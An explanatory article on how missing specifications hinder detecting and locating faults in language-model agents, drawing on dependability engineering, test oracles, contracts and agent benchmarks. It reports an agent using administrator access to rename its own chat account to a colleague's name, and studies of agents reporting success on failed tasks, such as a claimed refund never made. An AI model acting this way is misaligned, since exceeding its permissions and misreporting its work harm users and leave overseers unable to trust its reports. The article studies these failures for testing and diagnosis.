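# Why missing specifications make errors in language-model agents hard to detect and locate

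## What does a specification do for someone looking for a fault?

A language-model agent is a program in which the model chooses actions, such as web searches or database updates, over several steps towards a goal. Developers usually give an agent a prompt, some tools and the goal, but seldom a specification, which is a description of what the system and each of its parts must do, precise enough to judge their behaviour by. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue that missing specifications make systems of language models hard to check and repair. If nobody has written down what a part should do, an engineer has no standard for calling its output wrong and no grounds for identifying that part as the cause when the whole system fails.

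Most of the ideas behind this argument predate language models. They come from the study of dependable computers and from software testing, where people had to decide what counts as a failure before they could trace one to its source.

### Agents, components and traces

A language model by itself only turns text into text. To act, it needs a harness, the surrounding program that assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), treats the model and harness together as what is being tested.

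A component is any part of an agent system that an engineer could blame for a failure or replace. It may be the model, a prompt, a tool, a memory store, or one agent in a team of several. Engineers can choose how finely to divide the system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a component as a system with its own components, down to the level where further detail is of no interest. The boundaries between components matter because failures rarely stay within one component, according to *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), an empirical study of faults in agent software.

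The main evidence in any investigation is the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Some papers call it a trajectory or a transcript. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a 201-event trace from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes, and the agent had not copied the repository.

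### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Avižienis and colleagues define a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

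In the chat trace, the fault is the decision to rename an account when the agent could have searched the staff directory. The error is the false information in the agent's context that Alex Turner has received the question. The failure is that the run ends with no repository and no server. An investigator starts from the failure and works back through the error to the fault. Researchers on agents call this search "failure attribution", which means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failed run. They often call that step the "decisive step", though its definition varies between benchmarks.

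Plenty of errors never lead to a failure, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it. And some failures give no sign of themselves. In writing on agents, a silent failure is one that raises no error message and looks like success. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure, and keep "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all.)

Whether a problem is labelled a failure or a fault also depends on where the investigator draws the system's boundary. When one component fails, the next component receives its bad output as an external fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applies this to agents that reach their tools through a common protocol, MCP. If a tool server returns a wrong value, that is a failure of the server and an external fault for the agent. The study also separates content failures, where a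 result arrives but is wrong or unusable, from timing failures, where it arrives late or never.

All of these definitions depend on the phrase "correct service", which a specification has to define. Wang and colleagues write the specification of an agent's task as four items, *S* = (*G*, *I*, *A*, *B*). *G* is the condition that must hold at the end, *I* the conditions that must stay true throughout, *A* the set of actions the agent may take, and *B* the budget. For the chat task, *G* requires a copied repository and a running server. *A*, as Wang and colleagues read the task, excludes changes to the user directory. The agent failed to meet *G* and also violated *A* by renaming an account. If it had obtained the repository under its borrowed name, *G* would have held, but the run would still have broken the specification. Administrators often rename accounts, so the renaming can be recognised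 as an error only by comparing the trace with *A*.

### Stating the task and checking the result

Stoica and colleagues divide a specification into a statement specification, which describes the task, and a solution specification, which describes how to check whether a result is right.

Their example of a task with both a clear statement specification and a clear solution specification is "solve *x*³ − *x* = 0". Anyone can check a proposed answer by putting it back into the equation. For example, 1 passes because 1 − 1 = 0, while 2 fails because 8 − 2 = 6. "What is the longest river in the world?" has a clear statement specification but no solution specification. Everybody understands what it asks, but the question provides no way to check the reply, and a person who needs to ask it may well accept "the Mississippi".

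Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever decides whether an observed result is correct. It may be an expected answer, a rule, a person or another program. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978, and defines an oracle as a function that takes what a tester did and observed and returns a verdict of true or false. The function may be partial, which means that it gives no verdict for some behaviour. The paper judges an oracle by comparing it with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

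A cubic equation with the solutions −1, 0 and 1 shows how easily an oracle falls short. If the task is to find every solution, checking by substitution is complete, because it never rejects the right list, but it is not sound, because it also accepts the reply "1". To reject that reply, the checker also has to know that there are three solutions.

An outcome check is an oracle that tests only the final result. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends its run by reporting that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation, and the agent's message is not evidence either way. In the chat task, an outcome check for a repository and a server would catch the failure, but it would not cover the renamed account.

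Every oracle needs some basis for deciding what is correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, give the example of a function that tests for leap years. It correctly returns "false" for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but a tester who doesn't know that rule can't tell whether the answer is right. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes or acts as the oracle for ordinary software, and in just over half of them the verdict is not based on a specification. Developers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a run or a step was correct. Mughal and Bilal classify the judge as a mechanism for producing verdicts, which may be based on a written rule or only on what the model learned in training. Barr and colleagues note that where no automatic oracle exists, a person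 has to judge whether the result is correct.

### How a contract assigns blame

With an oracle for the whole system, an engineer can establish that it failed. To find out where, the engineer needs something similar for each component. Stoica and colleagues describe how this usually works for a database query engine. The engineer starts with the whole engine, finds the malfunctioning component, then the module inside it, and so on down to the instructions at fault. At each level, the engineer must be able to check one piece separately.

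A contract is a specification of one component that makes this possible. Its precondition states what the component may assume about its input, and its postcondition states what the component must guarantee about its output. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) illustrates this with a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a parcel of at most 5 kg, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the client sends an 8 kg parcel and it never arrives, the courier has broken no obligation. If a parcel that meets these conditions takes six hours, the courier is at fault. Meyer applies the same rule to software, where a broken precondition is a bug in the calling program and a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine it called.

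Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turn the rule into a procedure for machines such as self-driving cars. They write a contract as a pair (*a*, *g*) of assumptions and guarantees. A component honours it when *a* → *g* holds: if the assumptions are true, so are the guarantees. For any recorded run, a contract then has one of three values:

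- IDLE, if the assumptions are false. Nobody can blame the component.
- ACTIVE, if the assumptions and the guarantees are both true.
- FAIL, if the assumptions are true and the guarantees are false. The component is faulty.

Diagnosis means finding the contract whose value is FAIL. One of the paper's small examples has two components in a row. The first receives a number *x* between 0 and 2 and must return a *y* such that *x* + *y* ≤ 3. The second may assume that *y* ≤ 5 and must return a *z* such that *y* + 2*z* ≥ 6. Together these guarantee that 2*z* ≥ *x* + 3. If a log shows *x* = 1 and *z* = 1, the system has failed, because *z* should have been at least 2. Finding the faulty component requires *y*, the value passed between them. If *y* = 4, the first component broke its guarantee (1 + 4 is more than 3) and the second met its own (4 + 2 = 6). If *y* = 2, the first met its guarantee and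 the second broke its own (2 + 2 is less than 6).

A component can break its contract without affecting the final result, and Graebener and colleagues warn that a log may contain several errors that look relevant but are unrelated to the failure being investigated. Their method therefore records which component guarantees each system guarantee depends on, and checks only those. Several of the relevant components may still break their contracts in the same run. *Causality Analysis for Concurrent Reactive Systems (Extended Abstract)* (2019) treats identifying which of them caused the system to fail as a further problem.

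### A fare with and without taxes

The example with *x*, *y* and *z* varies the trace while the contracts stay fixed. Changing the contract for a single trace is just as instructive.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a plane ticket for no more than $600 in total. A fare finder searches for flights and returns a price of $560, which leaves out $80 in taxes. A booking component checks that $560 is under the limit and buys the ticket. The airline charges $640. The user's limit is a specification for the whole system, so we know the system failed, but we don't yet know where the fault lies.

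Suppose the finder's contract requires it to return fares with taxes included. Its input, a valid route and date, met the precondition. Its output should have been $640 but was $560, which violated the postcondition, so the finder is at fault. The booking component's contract allowed it to assume that the price it received was the full price. That assumption was false, so the booking component's contract is IDLE.

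If the contract instead requires base fares, before taxes, then the finder's output was correct. The booking component received the right input and was supposed to keep the total within the limit, but it never added the taxes. The fault is now in the booking component, even though the trace is the same.

Without a contract, an engineer can blame the finder for leaving out the taxes or the booking component for not adding them, and the trace supports either explanation. Meyer's rule for missing clauses treats a routine with no written postcondition as if its postcondition were "True", which every output satisfies. Neither component can break it, so neither contract comes out as FAIL. In *Design-by-Contract (DbC)*, a set of university lecture slides, Chen-Wei Wang (2019) instead blames both sides in a similar case. A program opens a bank account with a balance of −10, and the account code accepts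 it because its interface doesn't require a positive number. Blaming both components, like blaming neither, doesn't show which one to repair.

Adding the taxes in either the finder or the booking component would have stopped this purchase. But if two engineers each fix the half they think is broken, the system adds the taxes twice. A ticket that costs $560 ($480 plus $80 in taxes) then appears to cost $640, and the agent turns down a flight the user could afford.

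A partial contract may not help either. Many developers make a tool return its results in a fixed format, for example with a field named "fare" that must hold a number. Stoica and colleagues point out that such formats mostly govern an output's syntax and do little to specify its meaning. The number 560 satisfies the format under both readings. Meyer allows that general law and business practice are part of every contract, even when unwritten. An investigator could therefore rely on custom where it is settled, but a developer could sensibly design a fare tool either way.

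The same kind of mismatch led to the loss of a NASA spacecraft, according to the *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999). The orbiter was meant to pass Mars at 226 km and could survive no lower than 80 km, but it passed at an estimated 57 km. A ground program called "Small Forces" had reported the effect of the thrusters in pound-seconds. The people modelling the trajectory read the figures as newton-seconds, which made the effect seem too small by a factor of 4.45. The board could identify the program as defective because the interface documentation required metric units. If the documentation had required pound-seconds, the fault would have been the modellers', for failing to convert, even though the file and the crash were the same. The documentation could not explain how the mistake got through, so the board also listed eight contributing causes, including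 poor communication and inadequate training.

### Specifying a system that behaves at random

Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so an agent can take different actions on two runs of the same task. A precise specification is still possible. Stoica and colleagues illustrate this with the M/M/1 queue, a standard model from queueing theory in which customers arrive at random at an average rate λ and a single server deals with them at an average rate μ. Nobody can predict when the next customer will arrive, but the model gives exact values for the fraction of time the server is busy, λ/μ, and the average time a customer spends in the system, 1/(μ − λ). With 8 arrivals an hour and capacity for 10, the server should be busy 80% of the time and customers should spend an average of half an hour there. If long observation gave an average of two hours, this statistical check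 would show that the queue was not meeting its specification.

People who test agents already use measures like this. One that Anthropic describes, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time passes three attempts in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. A developer could also require a component to succeed on at least 95% of attempts. A component that just met this requirement would fail an average of once in 20 independent attempts, and would fail five or more times in only about one in 400 such tests, so a tester who saw five failures would have good reason to reject the component.

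A requirement of that form is less useful to someone examining the trace of one bad run, because a 95% success rate allows occasional failures. To blame a component for a particular run, they need a condition that must hold every time. Even components that behave randomly can have such conditions. For example, "every fare returned includes taxes" applies whichever flight the model picks.

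## Why are agents built on language models rarely fully specified?

A prompt is quick to write because it leaves out most of the details of a task. Stoica and colleagues show how much work a prompt saves with the example of sorting a list of numbers. Without a language model, a developer would write a detailed specification and then a program to carry it out. A language model will sort the list in response to a one-sentence prompt, which replaces both the specification and the program.

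Their central claim is that specifications make five things possible. With them, engineers can verify that a system works, debug it when it doesn't, divide it into modules, reuse those modules elsewhere, and let the system make decisions without supervision. Applied to the search for faults in agents, the claim leads to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. To call a result wrong, people need a standard for the whole task. To say which component made it wrong, they need a standard for each component.
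2. Developers describe an agent's work mainly in prompts, and prompts leave much of it open.
3. Little else fills the gap. The model comes with no contract, and people often have no settled criteria of their own.
4. Therefore, in many runs nobody can establish whether the result is wrong, or which component is at fault.

*Specifications* reports no experiments and relies instead on the history of engineering and a list of well-known failures, some of which fit the argument poorly. An Air Canada chatbot gave a customer the wrong refund policy, which the airline eventually had to honour. The airline had a correct policy, but the system didn't check the chatbot's answer against it. In another case, a Chevrolet chatbot agreed to sell a late-model car for $1. Stoica and colleagues suggest a rule about minimum prices, which would have blocked the offer, but the error was obvious without one.

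The first premise is therefore true only if "standard" includes common knowledge and policies kept elsewhere. The argument is strongest when neither settles a question, such as whether the fare includes taxes.

### Ambiguous wording and open-ended tasks

Stoica and colleagues give the example of a user who asks, "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" The user wants to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but the agent replies with the flight time from Venice, Italy, to Paris, France. The user can easily remove this ambiguity in the statement specification by naming the states and the means of transport. But even the clarified question doesn't help the user check the travel time in the reply.

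Ambiguity can also produce a silent failure. In another of their examples, a user asks for a Java program that counts how often the word "The" occurs in a file. The capital letter suggests that "the" should not count, but the generated program counts both. It prints a number and reports no error. The number is wrong only because it doesn't match what the user intended, which the prompt doesn't state.

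People often leave details unsaid. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that research on communication and linguistics treats underspecification as a common feature of human language. If a friend says "Let's meet at the market hall at 7", the listener can ask which entrance, remember where they met last time, or know from the friend's habits that 7 means the evening. An agent can also ask a clarifying question, but it often lacks the shared history. The same difficulty may arise when one agent instructs another.

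Some tasks are open-ended even when their wording is clear. If two driving routes from A to B take the same time, both are correct answers to a request for the fastest one. A request for a poem about a white horse in Shakespeare's style is much more open-ended. Stoica and colleagues call it inherently ambiguous because no practical amount of extra detail would settle what counts as a good answer.

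An agent's task leaves open both the result and the steps taken to reach it. An agent that needs a colleague's help might search the staff directory, post in a shared channel or ask a manager. A developer who prescribed one sequence of tool calls would reject runs that reached the same result by another sensible sequence. Developers also want the model in large part so that it can choose the steps. They therefore have good reason to specify the goal and leave the steps open, even though this makes a bad step harder to identify later.

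### A model without a contract

Developers can usually look up what a sorting routine accepts and returns, but a general-purpose language model has no comparable document. Its provider offers it for travel advice, programming and poetry, and doesn't promise a particular output for a particular input. Stoica and colleagues blame the lack of clear specifications for developers' few successes in combining several models into larger systems, even though developers reuse individual models constantly.

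Software engineers had already met this problem in other kinds of machine learning. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which used automated driving as its example, found that learned models lack both a requirements specification and a design specification. People train models partly because these specifications are so hard to write. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers collect labelled pictures and let a training algorithm find the pattern.

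Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2020 that a learned model without a specification cannot, strictly speaking, have a bug, because a bug is a place where an implementation departs from its specification. Training code can have bugs because it is supposed to carry out a known algorithm, but the trained model has no separate description to depart from. On this view, the model is itself a kind of specification, derived from data. El-Soufi and Fleischmann (2020) write in the seminar slides *SE4AI Requirements and Risks* that if the implementation is correct and the result is still wrong, it may be the wrong model.

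Engineers call checking a system against its specification "verification" and checking it against its users' needs "validation". By Kästner's argument, a model's mistakes are problems of validation rather than verification. Those mistakes can still do harm, and the argument doesn't extend to everything built around the model. The $640 plane ticket was still a failure in the ordinary sense, because it exceeded the limit the user had set.

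### Criteria that change as people read outputs

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found what they call "criteria drift", in which people's criteria for good output tend to shift once they start reading outputs. A developer who writes down the criteria before running anything may therefore still leave the specification incomplete.

In one study, nine practitioners who had built products with language models used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, turns them into automatic checks and compares the checks with the user's own grades. The outputs came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which was asked to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets.

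Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants, for example, had a rule that the entities must be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output with even one exception, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of them admitted to giving some bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier ones. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

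The prompt included an explicit instruction not to extract hashtags as entities, but participants interpreted it differently. One thought that if a tweet contained "#Nike", Nike should not appear in the list at all. Another wanted Nike in the list, without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which searched the output for the # character. An output listing "Nike" would pass that check, even though the first participant would consider it an error.

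Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine volunteers, who spent at most 40 minutes with the tool, nearly all on a task the researchers supplied. People may have firmer views about their own products. Still, a similar pattern appeared in much longer work for *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026), in which two doctoral students labelled the causes and effects of bugs in agent software. Their agreement was only slight at the start, moderate by the time they had labelled 30% of the data, and close to perfect by the end, after they had repeatedly discussed the cases on which they differed.

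Because of drift, the first version of a specification will probably be wrong in places, and someone has to read outputs to find them. An agent can still have a specification eventually.

### What happens when a prompt omits a requirement

Islam and colleagues studied 1,268 bug-related posts and code snippets and listed missing context, missing specifications and unclear instructions in prompts among the root causes. But such collections can't show how much prompts leave out, because developers report only the bugs they notice.

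In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied omissions from prompts experimentally. They call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. Their example is a prompt for a travel adviser that sets the role and tone and forbids bookings, but doesn't mention visas or bad weather.

The team drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from published prompts and from GPT-4o's suggestions about what might go wrong, and the team kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt in the main experiment stated a different 10 of the 20 requirements, so the team could compare how often outputs met the same requirement with and without the instruction. Scripts and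 LLM judges checked the outputs, and the LLM judges' verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time.

The main comparison used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which newer models have since surpassed. Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, outputs met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time, so omitting it made no practical difference. This share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather. Developers also specify things that models do anyway, since outputs met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the test prompt omitted them.

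Success on unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another as success on stated ones. When providers updated their models, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. For example, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o.

Suppose a travel company relies on visa reminders that its prompt never requested, and a model update stops them. Customers may suffer, but no output has violated the prompt. As in the plane ticket example, an engineer could blame either the new model or the prompt.

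Outputs met requirements less often when the prompt included all of them. They met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but many were met less often without any obvious conflict. When Yang and colleagues used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state, accuracy rose by 3.8% and the prompts became 41–45% shorter. They recommend deliberately leaving some requirements out of the prompt while continuing to test for all of them.

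This advice exposes a weak point in the second premise. A prompt instructs the model, whereas a specification gives people a standard for judging it. The two can be different documents, so a short prompt doesn't prove that the specification is missing. For example, a developer could keep a list of 20 requirements, put 10 in the prompt and check all 20. Such lists seem to be uncommon, though. Yang and colleagues cite studies in which developers start with a minimal prompt, look at some outputs and add an instruction whenever they see something they dislike.

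The experiment shows the effect of omitting requirements, but it can't show how often developers omit them, because the researchers chose to leave out half. Its three main tasks also each end in a single reply, while an agent may take dozens of steps. Newer models may well meet more of the requirements that developers leave unstated. The reasoning model o3-mini met about a fifth more of them than Llama 3.3 did. Such improvement would make failures rarer, but it would not give engineers a standard for identifying those that remain.

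### What the MAST figures count

Researchers often turn to MAST, a classification of failures in multi-agent systems, for evidence about agents themselves. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by closely reading 150 traces, then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven systems. Stoica, Zaharia and Joseph Gonzalez co-wrote both this study and *Specifications*.

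MAST divides failures into 14 types, in three categories. In the latest version, from October 2025, "system design issues" make up 44.2% of the failures, problems between agents about 32%, and inadequate checking of the result 23.5%. An earlier version called the largest category "specification issues". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cites it under that name, with a share of 41.77%, and describes the failures in MAST as the product of ambiguous prompts, badly specified roles and inadequate verification. A reader could easily conclude that missing specifications cause about two-fifths of failures. The contents of the category don't support that:

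| Type of failure in "system design issues" | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Repeating steps already completed | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |

An agent can disobey a specification only if it has been given one. Cemri and colleagues give three possible reasons for disobedience: a badly designed system, a poor prompt from the user, or a limitation of the model. In one of their cases, a user asked ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a new five-letter word every day. ChatDev produced a program with a fixed list of words. When a more explicit prompt ruled out a fixed word bank, ChatDev produced a fixed list again, along with new errors, so the result violated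 a clear instruction.

Repeated steps and lost history would be defects under almost any specification. Failing to ask for clarification, the type of failure most directly connected to missing information, accounts for 6.8% of failures and belongs to the category for problems between agents. The 44.2% is therefore not an estimate of the share of failures that missing specifications cause, or an upper or lower limit on it.

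The figure also depends on the kind of system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems behind MAST share a workspace and an orchestrator, the program or agent that coordinates the others. Step repetition and loss of history, as MAST defines them, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. These two failure types account for 18.5 of the 44.2 percentage points. Most of the traces came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer models may fail in different proportions. OpenAI's o1 labelled the full set, and in a comparison with human experts it found 77% of the failures they had marked.

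Cemri and colleagues tested two repairs to ChatDev. Changing the agents' roles so that the simulated chief executive had the final say raised task success by 9.4%, with the same model and user prompts. Adding a step that checked the program against the overall objective raised it by 15.6%. Stoica and colleagues would expect clearer duties and a better check to help, though many tasks still failed.

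### Ordinary software and partial specifications

People debug text editors and databases without complete specifications, so the lack of one can't be the whole reason agents are hard to debug. Stoica and colleagues accept that most software is only loosely specified. Formal languages such as TLA+ and Coq allow exact specifications, but writing them takes so much effort that engineers mostly reserve them for cases where failure has severe consequences, such as chip design or nuclear reactor control. Elsewhere, developers settle for tests of the most common inputs, or for conditions that exclude only some wrong outputs. For example, a postcondition may require that *a* > *b* without specifying the exact relation between them.

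In an ordinary program, the code partly makes up for a missing specification, because a developer wrote each step for a reason that another engineer can usually work out by reading it. An agent's steps don't exist until the model chooses them during the run. Stoica and colleagues compare debugging a system of language models to changing a few lines of a huge program and hoping for the best, without even a print statement. The comparison fits a single model better than an agent, because an agent's trace records its messages and tool calls, though it doesn't record what each step was supposed to achieve.

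Most everyday software, such as a text editor, has a user who notices a crash and restarts the program. Systems that must act alone, such as anti-lock brakes, tend to have much stricter specifications because nobody is there to catch a mistake. An agent that buys tickets or edits a database may have as little supervision as anti-lock brakes and a specification as loose as a text editor's.

Agents still have partial specifications. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's request, can run to thousands of words. Companies have written policies, tools have schemas that fix the form of each call, and some researchers extract checkable rules from all of these. Even a model that nobody can specify completely may have testable properties. *Model Testing beyond Accuracy*, a set of lecture slides from Machine Learning in Production, covers how to test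 part of a model's behaviour automatically using invariants, which are conditions that must always hold.

The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that agents come with no standards. Agents differ from ordinary software in how much is specified, and the difference is largest for intermediate steps. The user's request usually specifies something about the final result, policies forbid certain actions, and schemas govern the format of tool calls. Few of these documents specify what an agent should find out before it acts or what information it must pass to the next agent, yet these are the steps an engineer has to examine to find the fault.

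One of the MAST traces shows how difficult it is to specify an agent fully. A supervisor agent held a user's login details, and a phone agent knew from its documentation what format the username had to take. The phone agent never mentioned the format and the supervisor never asked, so the logins kept failing until the task failed. Cemri and colleagues label this "information withholding", which places the fault with the phone agent. But the instruction they describe only required agents like this one to seek clarification from the supervisor when they needed it. It didn't specify who had to volunteer the username format, or who had to ask after the first failed login.

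## How can a tester tell that an agent has failed?

The failed logins in that trace were visible as errors, but many agent failures aren't, and a tester has to notice that a run went wrong before looking for the fault. A test oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct, and software testers call the difficulty of finding a reliable one the oracle problem. The problem is harder for agents because many different results may be acceptable, and because a language model can describe an unfinished task as fluently as a finished one.

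### Many acceptable replies

In ordinary software, a tester can often choose an input and write down the expected output. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out that an agent may give different but equally acceptable replies to the same query, and that a reply that suits a product manager may not suit a technical lead. They call correctness in such systems "distributional rather than point-valued". The tester has to describe a range of replies that allows legitimate variation but excludes real failures.

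*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary smart-home agent. When a user says "It's too dark to read", the agent turns on the lights. Then the provider updates the model without notice, and the agent sometimes asks instead whether the user would like the reading lamp on. Both responses are sensible, so a developer who never decided which one the product should give can't tell whether the update broke anything.

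An agent's replies to the same input can vary, so one run may not show whether it has failed. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an atomic oracle, which judges a single run, from an aggregated oracle, which combines the verdicts on several runs of the same input. How to combine the verdicts depends on the requirement. If every reply must follow a fixed data format, a single violation is enough to fail the agent, but for a softer requirement such as politeness, a majority of good replies might be enough to pass. None of the three popular open-source testing tools that Dobslaw and colleagues examined in 2025 could combine repeated runs in this way.

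### Claims of success in failed runs

An airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database has no record of either. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success", meaning that the agent claims to have completed a task when the state of the system shows that it hasn't. This kind of silent failure is especially awkward because the customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive.

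Advani counted false successes, in which an agent fails but reports success, in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents used eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 1,730 of the runs failed. In 616 of the failed runs (36%), the agent's last message reported success. In another 753 (44%), the agent said it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person, and in the rest the last message was ambiguous. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. In that model's false successes, it tended to reason about why an action should have worked without checking whether it had.

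Advani sorted the messages by searching for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", and human labels matched the results in 91.5% of a sample of 200. These phrases would also match a message from an agent that did issue a refund, but for the wrong amount. The 36% is therefore best read as the share of failed runs that ended with a claim of success, and some of those agents may not have invented an action.

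Newer agents still overstate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test of whether recent models could discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

### Checking the final state

Advani could count false successes only because tau2-bench has outcome checks. For each task, somebody decided what end state would count as success and wrote it down as the target. When a run ends, a program compares the simulated environment with that target and scores the run 1 or 0.

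AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, payment, music and shopping apps, works in a similar way, and its agents also record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Advani examined the 1,879 failed runs in which an agent had recorded a status, excluding two agent designs that always recorded "success". The agent had recorded "success" in 75.8% of those runs. The agents used old models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a closing message.

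An outcome check can also miss forbidden steps, such as renaming the chat account. According to work that Advani cites, 27–78% of the runs that tau2-bench's predecessor scored as successes broke some procedure. The check will also fail a correct run if the target state is wrong.

The difficulty is larger outside a benchmark, where nobody has written a target state for each customer's request. A developer can still compare the agent's claims with the records. If the closing message mentions a refund of $686, the payment system should contain one. This check needs no specification of the customer's task, and it would expose the invented refund. It would miss a real refund to the wrong customer, because the message would match the records. Advani suggests reserving such checks, which compare a run directly with its environment, for high-stakes uses. Many tasks, such as writing a research summary,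 also change no database and so leave no record to inspect.

### Comparing one run with another

A tester who can't write down the right result can sometimes save a run that looked good and compare later runs with it. LangChain, whose framework many developers use to build agents, lists deterministic matching of an agent's steps as a testing method in its documentation. Such a test would immediately show that the smart-home agent had stopped turning on the lights.

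Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what a tester would cite to defend any oracle's verdict. Here the tester would cite the saved run, or the judgement of the person who accepted it. They note that an oracle based on a program's existing behaviour can catch later changes but not a bug that is already present. If the fare finder left out taxes in the saved run, the test would pass while the finder kept leaving them out and fail once somebody fixed the bug. Exact matching would also reject an agent that searched the staff directory before the company chat if the saved run had those searches in the opposite order.

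Metamorphic testing compares runs in another way. The tester changes the input and checks that the outputs are related as they should be, even if the right output for either input is unknown. Suppose a tester freezes a database of flights, so that prices can't change, and gives an agent two requests:

1. Find the cheapest flight from Boston to Denver on 3 June.
2. Find the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Denver on 3 June.

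The nonstop flights on that route and day are a subset of all the flights, so the cheapest nonstop flight can't cost less than the cheapest flight overall. If the agent answers $560 when asked for the cheapest flight and $510 when asked for the cheapest nonstop one, the tester can tell without looking up any fares that at least one answer is wrong. Either the first run missed a cheaper flight, or the $510 flight has a stop, costs more than the agent reported or doesn't exist.

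This relation follows from the meaning of "cheapest", so it holds for every route and date, and a program can generate thousands of such pairs. But a violation doesn't show which of the two runs went wrong, and some errors affect both runs alike. If the agent leaves out taxes both times and returns $480 and $500, the relation holds and the test passes.

A tester can also make a relation too strict. For example, a test that requires a reworded request to lead to the same booking raises a false alarm when the agent picks a different flight at the same price. Requiring only the same price would avoid this. Choosing a good relation therefore takes some understanding of which differences matter, and that is part of what a specification would contain.

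### Testing the code around the model

Much of an agent is ordinary code, which a tester can test in ordinary ways if the model's responses are fixed. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026), Kohl, Kruse and colleagues from BMW and Amazon Web Services replace the model with a mock that returns prepared responses. For a flight agent, the mock might always ask for fares from Boston to Denver. The test would then check the trace to confirm that the harness called the fare tool with that route and passed the returned price to the booking component. These checks are based on the developer's own design, which is usually definite for these parts.

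Kohl and colleagues contrast this with acceptance tests, which check whether the agent did what the user wanted without examining its internal workings. When an acceptance test fails, the tester knows that something is wrong but has little help finding the cause. A failed test of one component narrows the search considerably. Kohl and colleagues support this claim with case studies in which automated tests sped up diagnosis.

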